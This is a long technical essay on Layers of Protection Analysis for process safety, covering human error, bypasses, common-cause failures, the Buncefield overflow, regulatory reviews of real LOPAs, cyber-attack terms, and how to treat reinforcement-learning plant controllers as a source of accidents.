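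A SIL therefore combines a calculation for hardware with a judgment that good practice has kept other faults rare enough. That judgment is reasonable for a short program that compares a flow with a limit, though no calculation supports it. It is harder to make for software whose behavior comes from training instead of a written specification.

### The dispute over human error

LOPA's originators and the committees that write the standards have long disagreed about how to treat mistakes by the people who operate and maintain a SIF. A typical SIL verification includes the transmitter, the logic unit and the valve. But the shutdown also fails if a technician leaves a bypass switch on, forgets to reopen the small valve between a transmitter and the pipe, or miscalibrates both transmitters. LOPA counts everything that can defeat a layer, such as the block valves around a relief valve.

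A small chance of such a mistake can raise the PFD more than hardware failures do. If a SIF with a calculated PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) is in bypass by mistake 1 percent of the time, its PFD becomes 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015, which is SIL 1. Better instruments cannot restore SIL 2, because the bypass alone contributes 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2. For the heater, the same bypass raises the PFD from 0.0009 to about 0.011 and the fire frequency to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, eleven times the target. One month-long forgotten bypass every eight years is enough to produce a probability of about 0.01.

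*SIL-3, SIL-2, and Unicorns* (Dowell, Massello and colleagues, 2019) works through a trip that stops a compressor when the liquid level in a vessel gets too high. The trip has three level sensors and acts when at least two of them read high. Counting only the instruments, the PFD is 0.008, which makes the function SIL 2. For each maintenance step, the example assumes an error probability of 0.02, which the four engineers consider about average for the sites the consultancy has visited.

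Three sensors should protect against a single mistake, but one technician usually works on all three on the same day and may repeat it. If the chance of a mistake on the first sensor is 0.02, the chance of repeating it is about 0.5 on the second and, if that one is also wrong, about 0.75 on the third. The chance of getting all three wrong is then about 0.0077, almost 1,000 times higher than the 8 in a million (0.02³) expected if the mistakes were independent. Comparing the sensors' readings doesn't reveal the mistake in that case because they all agree.

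The example counts this probability once for connecting valves that stay closed and once for miscalibration. It then adds 0.02 for a bypass of the whole function and 0.02 for a bypass around the relay that stops the motor:

| How the plant maintains the trip | Instruments | Human error | Total PFD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One technician works on all three sensors in a day | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
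| Different shifts work on the sensors | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Different shifts, and the plant also guards against both bypasses | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

In the last case, a repeating alarm warns operators that the function is in bypass, and a second relay with a selector switch keeps one relay in the circuit at all times. The trip qualifies as SIL 2 only with both measures in place. Dividing the sensor work among shifts solves its intended problem but barely changes the total, because the two bypasses contribute much more to it.

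In 2008, staff at a chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia, bypassed a SIF to make a startup go more smoothly. Reactant entered a vessel that had no solvent in it, and the resulting explosion killed two people. It is less certain how often such mistakes happen. Dowell and colleagues cite data from Savannah River, an American nuclear site with excellent control of human error, where workers miscalibrated instruments with a probability of 0.007 and failed to restore equipment after maintenance with a probability of 0.005. Even the lower figure would put the heater's PFD at about 0.006. The 0.02 figure comes largely from the consultancy's own observations, and the paper says more industry data are needed.

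The example probably overstates the contribution of bypasses at many plants, since it treats the chance of a mistake as the chance that the SIF is out of service when a demand comes. The two are equal only if the mistake lasts until the next test. If a technician leaves a bypass on after 2 percent of yearly tests and an operator notices within a month, the SIF is out of service only about 0.17 percent of the time, which is still nearly twice the maximum PFD allowed for the heater.

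### Why the standards leave it out

Dowell writes that IEC 61511 "consciously omitted" human error from the PFD of a SIF. The standards class human error with systematic failures, and a note in IEC 61511 explains that many such factors can't be accurately quantified and that engineers often consider them qualitatively. The standard addresses bypasses by requiring a plant to take compensating measures whenever a SIF is out of service while the hazard is present, and to assess its safety systems periodically throughout their lives, as Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* describes. This approach treats a forgotten bypass as a management failure that the plant must prevent and correct, rather than as a property of the design.

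Keeping the two apart makes technical sense because testing more often reduces hidden hardware faults but gives people more chances to make mistakes. An American guide to SIL calculations from 2002 included a term for systematic failures that shrank as tests became more frequent, and the 2015 edition dropped it. Dowell and colleagues agree with the change because more testing doesn't make people less likely to err. If a technician has a 1 percent chance of leaving the bypass on at each test, and it then stays on until the next test, the SIF is in bypass 1 percent of the time whether the tests are yearly or monthly.

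Limiting the calculation to instruments also makes designs easier to compare, since everybody uses the same boundary and similar failure data. Adding a guess of 0.01 or 0.02 for human error would make a good design and a mediocre one look almost the same.

But a LOPA multiplies the PFD by the frequency of demands to estimate how often people might die, and the reason the shutdown failed does not matter for that estimate. Bridges and colleagues are therefore right that the LOPA figure should include human error, even if the SIL calculation doesn't. The objection that nobody can quantify human error is weak for bypasses, because a control system can record every minute that a function spends in bypass. Joint miscalibration is harder to measure, though calibration records would at least show whether the same person calibrated both sensors on the same day with the same instrument.

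It is unclear how many plants have this problem. In Process Improvement Institute's *Accounting for human error probability in SIL verification*, Bridges says that in 99 percent of the SIL 2 and SIL 3 calculations his firm has checked, the calculated PFD is far from the PFD of the complete layer. He gives no sample size, and the result depends mostly on the firm's estimate of human error. He also says that a PFD of 0.001 is nearly impossible to achieve within the full boundary. If he is right, no single shutdown function is likely to meet the heater's requirement, and the company would do better to change the design or add a different kind of layer.

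### Counting one function as two

Bridges and colleagues have seen companies split a SIF in two to get a lower PFD. The heater's shutdown has two transmitters, one logic unit and two valves. An analyst could describe it as two SIFs, each with one transmitter, one valve and the logic unit, and enter both in the LOPA. With yearly tests, each would have a PFD of 0.0025 + 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0126, and multiplying the two PFDs gives 0.00016. The correct figure for the same equipment is 0.0015, about nine times higher.

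The multiplication treats the single logic unit as two and leaves out β. The equipment has to go into the LOPA as one SIF.

### Sharing devices with the control loop

The PFD formulas assume that the SIF is independent of the control system whose failures it has to handle. Suppose the flow control loop and the fuel shutdown share one transmitter to save money, and a fifth of the loop's failures come from that transmitter reading too high. Those failures happen 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 times a year, and the shutdown can't detect any of them. The operator's response to the tube-temperature alarm stops nine out of ten, which leaves 0.002 fires a year, 200 times the target. The shutdown's calculated PFD doesn't affect this rate, because the transmitter the shutdown relies on has already failed in every one of these cases.

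Valves raise a similar problem. Some plants have the control system repeat the shutdown system's commands, so that the ordinary fuel control valve closes along with the shutdown valve. This is a sensible precaution, but Bridges and colleagues say that the SIL calculation can't count the control valve if a control system failure starts the scenario. A heater with one of each then counts as having only the shutdown valve, which has a PFD of 0.01 before the sensors and logic are included.

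### When demands come more often than tests

The usual treatment of frequent demands overstates the risk, unlike splitting and sharing, which understate it. In an example from Bridges and colleagues, a layer with a PFD of 0.01 and yearly tests has to act ten times a year. The standard LOPA formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year. However, a PFD of 0.01 with yearly tests means that the layer fails 2 × 0.01 ÷ 1 = 0.02 times a year. Each failure can lead to at most one accident if somebody repairs the layer after each accident, so the correct frequency is 0.02 a year.

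The formula overstates the accident frequency because it treats a hidden fault as lasting until the next test, half a year on average, and counts every demand in that time as a separate accident. With ten demands a year, the first usually comes within a few weeks of the fault and reveals it by causing the accident. The analyst should therefore replace the original cause's frequency with the layer's own failure rate as the initiating event frequency. Any other layers then reduce that frequency as usual.

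Bridges and colleagues apply this method when demands come more than twice as often as tests. When demands come exactly twice as often, the two methods agree, because 2/T demands a year multiplied by λT/2 is λ. Above that demand rate, the standard formula gives a frequency higher than the layer's failure rate, λ, which is impossible.

The mistake may lead a company to buy protection it doesn't need, or to test more often for little benefit. Under the standard formula, testing every six months would cut the frequency from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. If demands come at random, the frequency would actually fall only from about 0.018 to 0.016, because a demand would still usually reveal the fault before a test does. Better equipment or fewer demands would lower the frequency much more.

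### Claims above 10,000

A company that needs more risk reduction than one SIF provides may add a second SIF, a hard-wired trip or a control system layer, and multiply the risk reduction factors. If the product exceeds 10,000, the company has to reconsider the design and do the quantitative analysis IEC 61511 requires, as it would for control system layers. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* points out that the threshold is the same whether the company uses one SIS, several, or control system interlocks as well. According to Control Global, the analysis has to cover systematic failures, which the PFD formulas omit.

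The heater is exactly at the threshold. If a burst tube could kill several people, the target in the training slides would be ten times stricter, and the instruments would have to reduce the risk by a factor of 100,000. Suppose the company proposes two separate shutdown functions with a PFD of 0.001 each. If they failed independently, together they would reduce the risk by a factor of a million. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance that the same maintenance crew has left both in bypass, they can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 10,000, however reliable their instruments are.

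## Checking how far the result can be trusted

By this calculation, the heater now meets its target. The flow loop fails 0.1 times a year, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the fuel shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, which gives 10⁻⁵ fires a year. A reviewer can check that multiplication in a minute, but it takes much longer to find out how wrong the three inputs could be and whether they are likely to be wrong together.

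### Errors in the same direction

Bridges and colleagues estimate that a failure frequency or PFD is usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. They consider targets just as uncertain, because most companies set them by running similar calculations on scenarios that experts already thought were well protected.

These errors would average out only if some inputs were too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Bridges and colleagues think it more likely that they all err in the same direction, because the same management looks after all the equipment and people. A plant that postpones calibrating its flow loop probably also postpones testing its fuel valves, and if it is short of staff, it probably skips the operators' drills too.

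Suppose that everything at the heater is three times worse than the analyst assumed:

| | In the LOPA | Three times worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flow control loop fails | 0.1 a year | 0.3 a year |
| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fuel shutdown fails | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Fires | 0.00001 a year | 0.00027 a year |

The heater now catches fire 27 times as often as the target allows, although each input is well within its factor of ten. If the three errors were independent and each typically a factor of three, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 7. If each error were a factor of ten, the product would be off by about 54 if they were independent and by 1,000 if they all went the same way. Bridges and colleagues still attach a factor of ten to the final result. That is right only if the errors cancel, which they say isn't a good assumption.

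A reviewer should therefore change inputs one at a time and also worsen all those that depend on the same crew together, to see whether the decision changes. The combined test reveals more. Making any one of the heater's inputs three times worse only triples the fire frequency, but if the loop and the operator are both three times worse, the decision changes because the shutdown would need a PFD of about 1.1×10⁻⁴, near the limit of SIL 3.

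### Is anything below 10⁻⁴ a year supportable?

Bridges and colleagues go further and call any calculated risk below 10⁻⁴ a year "meaningless and not supportable". They argue that at such low frequencies, mistakes by the people who operate and maintain all the layers very likely outweigh everything else. Both the heater's 10⁻⁵ and its target are below that limit. They would use LOPA to compare options but would not trust the number itself. For example, the calculation can show that a second fuel valve would reduce the heater's risk more than a better logic unit would, even if nobody knows the true fire frequency.

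Their main evidence comes from nuclear power. They write that operators had to prove a core meltdown risk of 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year to get a license, and that hundreds of risk studies arrived at the required figure. The world's reactors had eight meltdowns, five of them publicly reported, in about 9,000 reactor-years. That is about 10⁻³ per reactor per year, a thousand times the predicted rate.

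Other counts support the observed rate. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, counts 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* lists 10 core-damage events in more than 19,000 reactor-years through 2021, counting the three melted cores at Fukushima as one event.

| Count | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
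| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridges and colleagues, all | 8 | 9,000 | 9×10⁻⁴ |
| Bridges and colleagues, publicly reported | 5 | 9,000 | 6×10⁻⁴ |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 8×10⁻⁴ |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 5×10⁻⁴ |

The figure of 9,000 reactor-years is badly out of date for a 2026 paper, since the industry adds about 450 a year and must have passed that total around 2000. But the paper's rate is about right.

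The 10⁻⁶ prediction is the weak part. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a subsidiary goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage, and does not intend its safety goals to be used in specific licensing decisions. The 10⁻⁶ may come from a guideline for a large release of radioactive material, which according to NRC (1998) was only a proposal for further study. A large release is rarer than a meltdown because the containment building must also fail or leak. Some manufacturers do predict meltdown rates below 10⁻⁶. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, quotes one meltdown in 1.6 million years for the EPR and one in two million for the AP1000. But these are new designs that account for almost none of the operating record.

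*General Conclusions* gives calculated rates of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, so the gap is a factor of 10 to 100, not 1,000. That is still serious, because at a true rate of 10⁻⁴ you would expect about two events in 19,000 reactor-years, and the chance of ten or more would be about 3 in 100,000.

So analysts using methods much more elaborate than LOPA, such as fault trees and event trees, still produced figures that were too low, but this doesn't give a correction factor for LOPA. A nuclear study adds up all the routes to a meltdown, and if the analysts miss one, the total is too low even when every probability in it is right. A LOPA result covers only one route. Visualizing Energy also cautions that dividing past events by reactor-years overstates the risk of core damage.

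The comparison doesn't establish a limit at 10⁻⁴ either. Bridges and colleagues reason that if nuclear analysts were wrong by a factor of 1,000 at 10⁻⁶, chemical engineers are likely wrong by a factor of 100 at 10⁻⁴. They admit they can't prove how fast the uncertainty grows, and their starting factor of 1,000 is too high. Their argument about shared staff is stronger and doesn't depend on the nuclear figures. A forgotten bypass alone can put the heater above 10⁻⁴, as the shutdown calculation showed.

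### What failed at Buncefield

Tank 912, the petrol tank that overflowed at Buncefield in 2005, had a level gauge with alarms and a separate high-level switch. The two would have looked independent on a diagram, but both failed on the same night. HSE and the Environment Agency, which together regulate major hazards in England as the COMAH Competent Authority, investigated for more than four years, and their report, *Buncefield*, describes how the failures happened.

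Petrol began flowing into the tank from a pipeline at 6:50 p.m. on Saturday, December 10. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the level on the control room screen stopped rising. The gauge had three high-level alarms, but all of them used the stuck reading, so none could sound. The supervisors relied on these alarms to know when a tank was getting full. They also had no display of the pipeline's flow rate and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour shortly before the explosion.

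The switch should then have closed the incoming valves and sounded its own alarm. It had a test lever with three positions. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and leaving it horizontal put the switch in service. The lowered position was for tanks where the switch had to detect a *low* level, and in Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer hadn't explained this. The installer's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they left it off. After a periodic test, the lever could stay down or fall down, so the test itself could introduce a hidden fault.

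At 5:37 a.m. petrol started to spill from vents in the tank's roof. There was no wind, and a white vapor cloud spread until it was about 360 meters across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed it and warned the staff. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which also started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 liters of petrol had escaped by then. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people.

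The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on August 31. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. At other times they called Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that had also installed the switch, but it never properly identified the cause. Nobody recorded the pattern in the defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often it happened.

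The gauge failed fourteen times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year, whereas a LOPA typically assumes 0.1 failures a year for a control loop. Most of these failures presumably couldn't have caused an overflow, because the tank wasn't filling or somebody noticed in time. Even so, an analyst who entered 0.1 failures a year for the gauge and a PFD of 0.1 for the switch, whose PFD was 1 with its lever down, would have described a much better-run site.

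Other safeguards were also in poor condition. Nobody had ever connected the on-screen emergency stop button for the tank valves, and several supervisors didn't know this. The walls around the tanks leaked at joints and where pipes passed through. Staff had seen some of these leaks before the accident, but nobody had repaired them. Supervisors sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. They had brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full.

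A LOPA would also have underestimated the severity of the explosion. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected such a severe explosion from what was known at the time. A reviewer could have found the sticking gauge in the maintenance records and the missing padlock by looking at the switch, but neither check would have revealed the severity error. A court later convicted five companies, and their fines and costs came to almost £10 million, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

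### What reviewers found in real LOPAs

After the accident, British fuel depots sent HSE their LOPAs for overfilled tanks. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, HSE's research report RR716, compared 15 of these studies and reviewed seven in detail. They took the companies' descriptions of their sites at face value. All the studies concerned much the same accident, but the figures had an enormous range:

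| | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All causes of overfilling together | 0.0002 a year | 12 a year |
| Conditional modifiers multiplied together | 0.0004 | 0.07 |
| Protection layers multiplied together | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Accident frequency with no credit for protection layers | 2×10⁻⁷ a year | 0.04 a year |

(The second row leaves out a study for which the report lists a probability of 10, presumably a misprint.)

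Some of the range reflects real differences between the sites. They fill their tanks at different rates, and two of the studies were about kerosene, which is harder to ignite than petrol. Three studies, including both kerosene studies, found no need for more protection. But even without those three, the highest accident frequency is more than 3,000 times the lowest.

The recommendations varied much less. Eleven studies list SIL 2 as the target for a shutdown function. By their own figures, the PFD still needed ranged from 0.0005, which is SIL 3, to 0.47, which requires less risk reduction than SIL 1 provides. Only two of the 11 were in the SIL 2 range. The analysts, mostly consultants, seem to have decided that a depot like Buncefield should have a SIL 2 shutdown, whatever the calculation gave. Chambers and colleagues thought it was good to recommend such systems, given the problems with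 the studies.

All 15 studies used numbers from the tables in IEC 61511 without enough justification, which was the most common fault. Some analysts also split a cause into several steps and multiplied the error probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can make the cause look very rare. One study took credit for staff training and for the fire alarm. Only one study included a sensitivity analysis, and it varied a single input.

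After *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* came out in December 2009, regulators asked for new LOPAs from about 50 sites. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, found that these had more supporting evidence than earlier LOPAs but many of the same faults. At one site, a second operator checked the first one's gauge reading by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. HSE's specialists consider 0.001 very low even for one operator, and two people who work together are not independent. If the second operator missed just one in ten of the first one's mistakes, the combined probability would be 100 times higher.

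A reviewer can find most of the faults in these two reviews with a few checks:

| Fault in the studies | What to check |
| --- | --- |
| The tank gauge counts as a cause and again as a protection layer | List the sensor, logic, valve and person behind every entry, and look for repeats |
| Low staffing justifies both a low chance that somebody is present and a low chance of death | Read each modifier as a probability *given* all the earlier ones |
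| A study of deliveries by ship leaves out the ship's pumps and the radio | Follow the action until the flow has stopped |
| An engineer knows only that the company has always used a number | Ask for the source, and whether it covers the same equipment in the same service |
| Two published sources agree exactly | Check whether one copied the other |

Chambers and Pearson also recommend drawing the danger area on a map of the site. Based on the damage at Buncefield, they extend it 250 meters from the tank for people outdoors and 400 meters for people in ordinary buildings. Some analysts had used smaller areas and so may have underestimated the number of deaths.

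### An attacker as a common cause

Hardware in two separate systems rarely fails at the same moment by chance, but an attacker can disable both on purpose. Many plants have a data link between the BPCS and the SIS so that each can read the other's instruments. An attacker can break into the SIS directly, or take over the BPCS first and reach the SIS through the link. The second route may be easier because the SIS trusts the BPCS.

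Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, added these routes to the LOPA formula. With simpler symbols than theirs, it becomes:

**Highest allowed PFD of the SIS hardware = [T − aD − bL(1 − D)] ÷ [(c − bL)(1 − D)]**

- T is the target frequency.
- D is the probability that a direct attack has disabled the SIS.
- L is the probability that an attacker who controls the BPCS gets through the link to the SIS.
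- c is the accident frequency without the SIS.
- a is the accident frequency when a direct attack has disabled the SIS. It is higher than c because the attacker may go on to disable the BPCS.
- b is the accident frequency with neither system working, multiplied by the probability that an attacker takes over the BPCS.

If D and L are zero, the formula reduces to T ÷ c, as in an ordinary LOPA. Otherwise, attacks use up part of the target, so the hardware has to be more reliable.

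Their example is a chemical reactor that can overflow, with a target of 10⁻⁶ a year. An ordinary LOPA requires a risk reduction factor of 113. With D at 0.003 and L at 0.043, the requirement rises to about 500. Both are SIL 2, but a function built to meet only the first figure could miss the target by a wide margin. Raising D to 0.004 increases the required factor to about 1,400, which is SIL 3. If D is above about 0.0067, no SIS is reliable enough, even with a perfectly secure link. The heater has a similar limit. A 0.001 chance that an intruder has disabled its shutdown uses up its entire allowed PFD, so better valves can't bring it within the target.

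The formula is probably too lenient. It multiplies the frequency of attacks that start an accident by the chance that *both* systems fail. But an attack that starts the accident by taking over the BPCS has already made the BPCS fail, so the paper's worksheet gives it no credit in that case. Correcting the formula and using the paper's other figures gives about 4.5×10⁻⁷ overflows a year from such attacks, nearly half the target. The total is then about 1.2×10⁻⁶ a year even if the SIS hardware never fails, so no SIL would be high enough to meet the target.

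None of these figures deserves much trust. Tantawy and colleagues based their attack probabilities on their own attempts to break into a test system and on a public database of software weaknesses, and they present these probabilities only as an illustration. They concede that nobody can accurately estimate how often outsiders will attack. An attacker also chooses when to attack and can learn from a failed attempt. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to change. A company can remove the link, make it one-way, or add a safeguard that isn't connected to any network, such as a hard-wired button that cuts the heater's fuel.

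### When to use a fault tree instead

Bridges and colleagues require a fault tree or an event tree whenever layers aren't independent. That applies to shared people as well as shared equipment. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that one maintenance crew has disabled both the heater's alarm and its fuel shutdown. A fault tree includes that as a separate way for both to fail:

**0.1 × (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.001) = 0.00011 fires a year**

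This is 11 times the LOPA result, and nearly all of it is due to crew error, which has no row in the LOPA worksheet.

A more detailed method also makes sense when the requirement is very strict. An ISA report quoted by Bridges and colleagues allows companies to choose a SIL by judgment at first, but recommends a quantitative study for any function assigned SIL 3 or 4. Companies should probably also do a quantitative study when a reasonable change to the inputs would alter the decision, as it does for the heater.

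A fault tree corrects the structure of the calculation but not the data, so the analyst still has to estimate that 0.001. The nuclear studies used fault trees and were still too optimistic. If the doubt is about how often a gauge sticks, checking maintenance records is a better use of the time.

### Too many LOPAs, or too few?

Bridges and colleagues think companies run far too many LOPAs. They argue that the extra studies distract teams from finding hazards and take resources away from maintaining the layers a plant already has. They would skip LOPA where a standard already prescribes the safeguards. For a packaged boiler, which is similar to the heater, American fire-protection rules cover nearly every scenario. The greatest risk was to the operator who stood in front of the furnace to light the burner, and the remedy was to move the operator's station.

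In LOPA's favor, one of its originators has found that less experienced teams make more consistent decisions with it than by their own judgment. The same paper argues in response that if a team can't judge risk, the company shouldn't trust that team to find the hazards either.

That reply overlooks how rare these fires are. A team may know the heater well enough to list every way it can lose flow and still have no feeling for the difference between one fire in 1,000 years and one in 100,000, since nobody has experience of either. The British reviews are a better objection, because they show that LOPA doesn't make analysts consistent by itself. But the reviewers could find the faults only because the analysts had written down their assumptions. If the site with the two operators had recorded only that overfilling was "unlikely", the reviewers would have had no one-in-a-million figure to question.

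## Entering an AI controller as a cause of accidents

The heater calculation starts from a flow loop that fails 0.1 times a year, a figure for ordinary control loops, which follow rules written by engineers. An AI controller chooses its actions using a model trained on data or simulation. If an AI controller ran the heater and shut off the flow by mistake, the tubes would overheat in the same way and the same safeguards would have to act, but the analyst would need a different frequency for the cause.

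### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Since 2022, an AI controller has run a column at ENEOS Materials' synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat from other parts of the plant warms the column, and steam supplies the rest of the heat. Rain or snow can quickly upset the balance. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026) reports that the plant had tried to automate the two waste-heat valves with a predictive model and with fixed rules, and that neither worked. Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

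The plant and the control-system maker Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and adjusts itself according to a score. The model learned on a simulator of the plant and, according to Chai, needed only 30 to 40 learning cycles. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers then compared the model's behavior with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months the model only gave advice, and operators entered the valve settings they accepted (Control Global, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, 2026).

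On January 17, 2022, the model began to move the valves itself, and it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it operated the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant had formally adopted the system. By 2026 the system had been in operation for more than four years.

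The companies say that steam use fell by 40 percent compared with manual control, and that the model has caused no problems. These are their own figures, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The figures mostly cover energy and product quality, not how often an alarm or interlock had to act.

The plant's existing alarms and interlocks still work, fixed rules limit what the model can do, and operators can switch the AI off and return to ordinary control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, says the model "was never the only safety barrier".

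Other AI controllers control more equipment. At a refinery in Kawasaki, ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks have used one on a butadiene unit since January 2023. According to Preferred Networks (2023), it adjusts nine valves at once. ENEOS (2024) reports that a second one has run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024, with 930 sensors and 13 valves. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI models control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results in which steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and operators intervened far less often.

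### Advice, set points and valves

How an AI error reaches the process depends on what the AI is allowed to change. Yokogawa distinguishes three degrees of authority, which would look like this at the heater:

| The AI's authority | At the heater | What turns an error into a low flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advises | Suggests a flow, which the operator may enter | The operator accepts the suggestion |
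| Enters set points | Changes the flow that the ordinary loop aims for | The loop does what it is told |
| Moves valves | Positions the flow valve directly | Nothing further |

The model at Yokkaichi moves valves. If an AI only advises, the analyst would enter its mistakes as operator errors, because a person makes the change. If the AI enters set points, the ordinary control loop still corrects for disturbances, but it will hold the flow accurately at whatever set point it is given, even a dangerously low one.

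*"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) is a study by the certification company DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator. DNV expected the petroleum industry to begin with advisory uses and to put AI into control functions in the longer term. When the study was published, the AI in Kawasaki had already been moving the valves of a crude unit for most of a year.

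### What the 0.1 a year takes for granted

An analyst who enters 0.1 failures a year for an ordinary control loop makes four assumptions that are harder to justify for an AI controller: the loop fails at a steady rate, somebody can tell when it has failed, records from similar loops apply to it, and one failure starts one scenario.

Ordinary control loops mostly fail because a part wears out or breaks. An AI controller can close the heater's flow valve even when every part works, because its training produced the wrong action for the situation. This is a systematic failure, and it can happen again whenever the situation recurs. The failure rate therefore depends on the plant as well as the model. Suppose the model mishandles half of all switches to a heavier oil, and the refinery makes such a switch once in five years. The model then causes 0.1 low flows a year. If the refinery starts to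 switch every month, the same model causes 6 a year.

Ordinary software has the same weakness, and Markussen and colleagues think dangerous AI behavior is often a special case of it. But the rule inside an ordinary flow loop is short and has run in a vast number of plants, and an engineer can work out what it will do in a given situation more easily than anyone can for a trained model.

A failed loop usually leaves some sign, such as a frozen reading or a valve that doesn't respond to the controller. Markussen and colleagues point out that there may be no alarm at all when a model is used in a situation it wasn't trained for. An odd valve movement isn't a reliable sign of a mistake either. The staff at Yokkaichi value the AI partly because it makes moves that people would never think of, so an operator who stopped it at every surprise would lose much of the benefit. At the heater, the first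 clear evidence of a mistake might be the tube-temperature alarm.

An AI controller is most likely to make mistakes in the conditions where it has been tested least. Plants have plenty of data on normal operation and little on faults and accidents. A simulator can fill some of the gap, but only with upsets that its builders thought of and modeled correctly. The heater's model might have been trained on thousands of hours of steady flow and never on a pump that slows down without stopping.

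### Which record belongs to which model

Analysts can use one failure frequency for all flow loops because the loops are so alike. But for a model trained to control one column, they have only that column's operating history to work from, and they have to start a new history each time the model is retrained.

Even at Yokkaichi, it is unclear how long the current model's record is. Yokogawa's account says a new version of the model, with better stability, began operation in April 2022, so the 35-day test was of an earlier version. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. Chai lists zero model changes but also says the model learned new process dynamics after a modification in the second year. These statements may refer to different periods. An analyst would need the date of every version before counting any of the four years.

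The old version's record is worth something, but less than it seems. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied protection software that engineers replace with a version they believe is better. Suppose the old version is known to fail with probability *p* each time it has to act, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else, the worst case is:

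**Expected failure probability of the new version = 1 − c(1 − p)**

With *p* at 0.001 and *c* at 0.9, the result is about 0.1. The old version's good record has little effect on this figure, because nothing limits how bad the new version could be in the one case in ten where it is worse.

Littlewood and colleagues show that even when the new version is certain to be better, an assessor who starts from the old version's range of likely failure rates and then adds the new version's failure-free tests gets a result that is too optimistic. For example, suppose the old software was equally likely to be perfect or to fail every time. A single success would prove it perfect. The new software is equally likely to be perfect or to fail one time in ten, so it is certainly no worse. But its fault is harder to detect, so after one success there is still a 47 percent chance that it is faulty.

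### One model, many valves

A stuck flow valve at the heater reduces the flow but doesn't change the burners' firing. A model that controls both flow and fuel could reduce the flow and increase the firing at the same time. The tubes would then heat faster than in the scenario the engineers used to calculate the operator's response time.

A model can also disturb several units at once. Suppose a refinery uses the same model on five heaters and it mishandles a change of feed on all of them. The LOPA for each heater would still list one low flow at the usual frequency and an operator PFD of 0.1, but the operator would face five alarms. If the operator has 15 minutes to respond and each heater takes 8 minutes, there is time for only one. The analyst should therefore treat the five low flows as a single event and give the operator little or no credit for most of them.

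The hazard study before the LOPA should still find the low flow, since its questions are about the process and not about who controls it. It is less likely to find the reasons an AI might cause low flow. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to cover how a model is developed and its internal structure. It gives some of the old guide words additional meanings, so "less" can now refer to too little data as well as too little water. At the heater, a team might then ask how many pump failures the simulator included. Qi and colleagues tried the method on an underwater vehicle, so how well it works on a refinery unit is still unknown.

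### Running closer to the limit

Better control keeps a process steadier, which often lets a plant run closer to its limits without crossing them. This usually saves energy or raises output, but it leaves less time to respond when control fails. The AI at Yokkaichi keeps the column's level within about 5 percent of its target, and the staff would like 2 percent.

Suppose that after a loss of flow the heater's tubes warm by 10 °F a minute, and that the alarm sounds 300 °F below the temperature at which they burst. The operator has 30 minutes and must finish responding within half that time for the response to count as a protection layer. An AI controller is then introduced that runs the tubes hotter, and engineers raise the alarm setting by 150 °F to stop it sounding in normal operation. The operator now has 15 minutes and must finish within 7.5. Responding from the control room takes 8 minutes,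 so it no longer counts as a layer, and the heater loses a tenfold reduction in risk even though the AI hasn't failed.

Markussen and colleagues add that small deviations are hard for people to notice, which matters more when the margins are small too.

### Compared with the people it replaces

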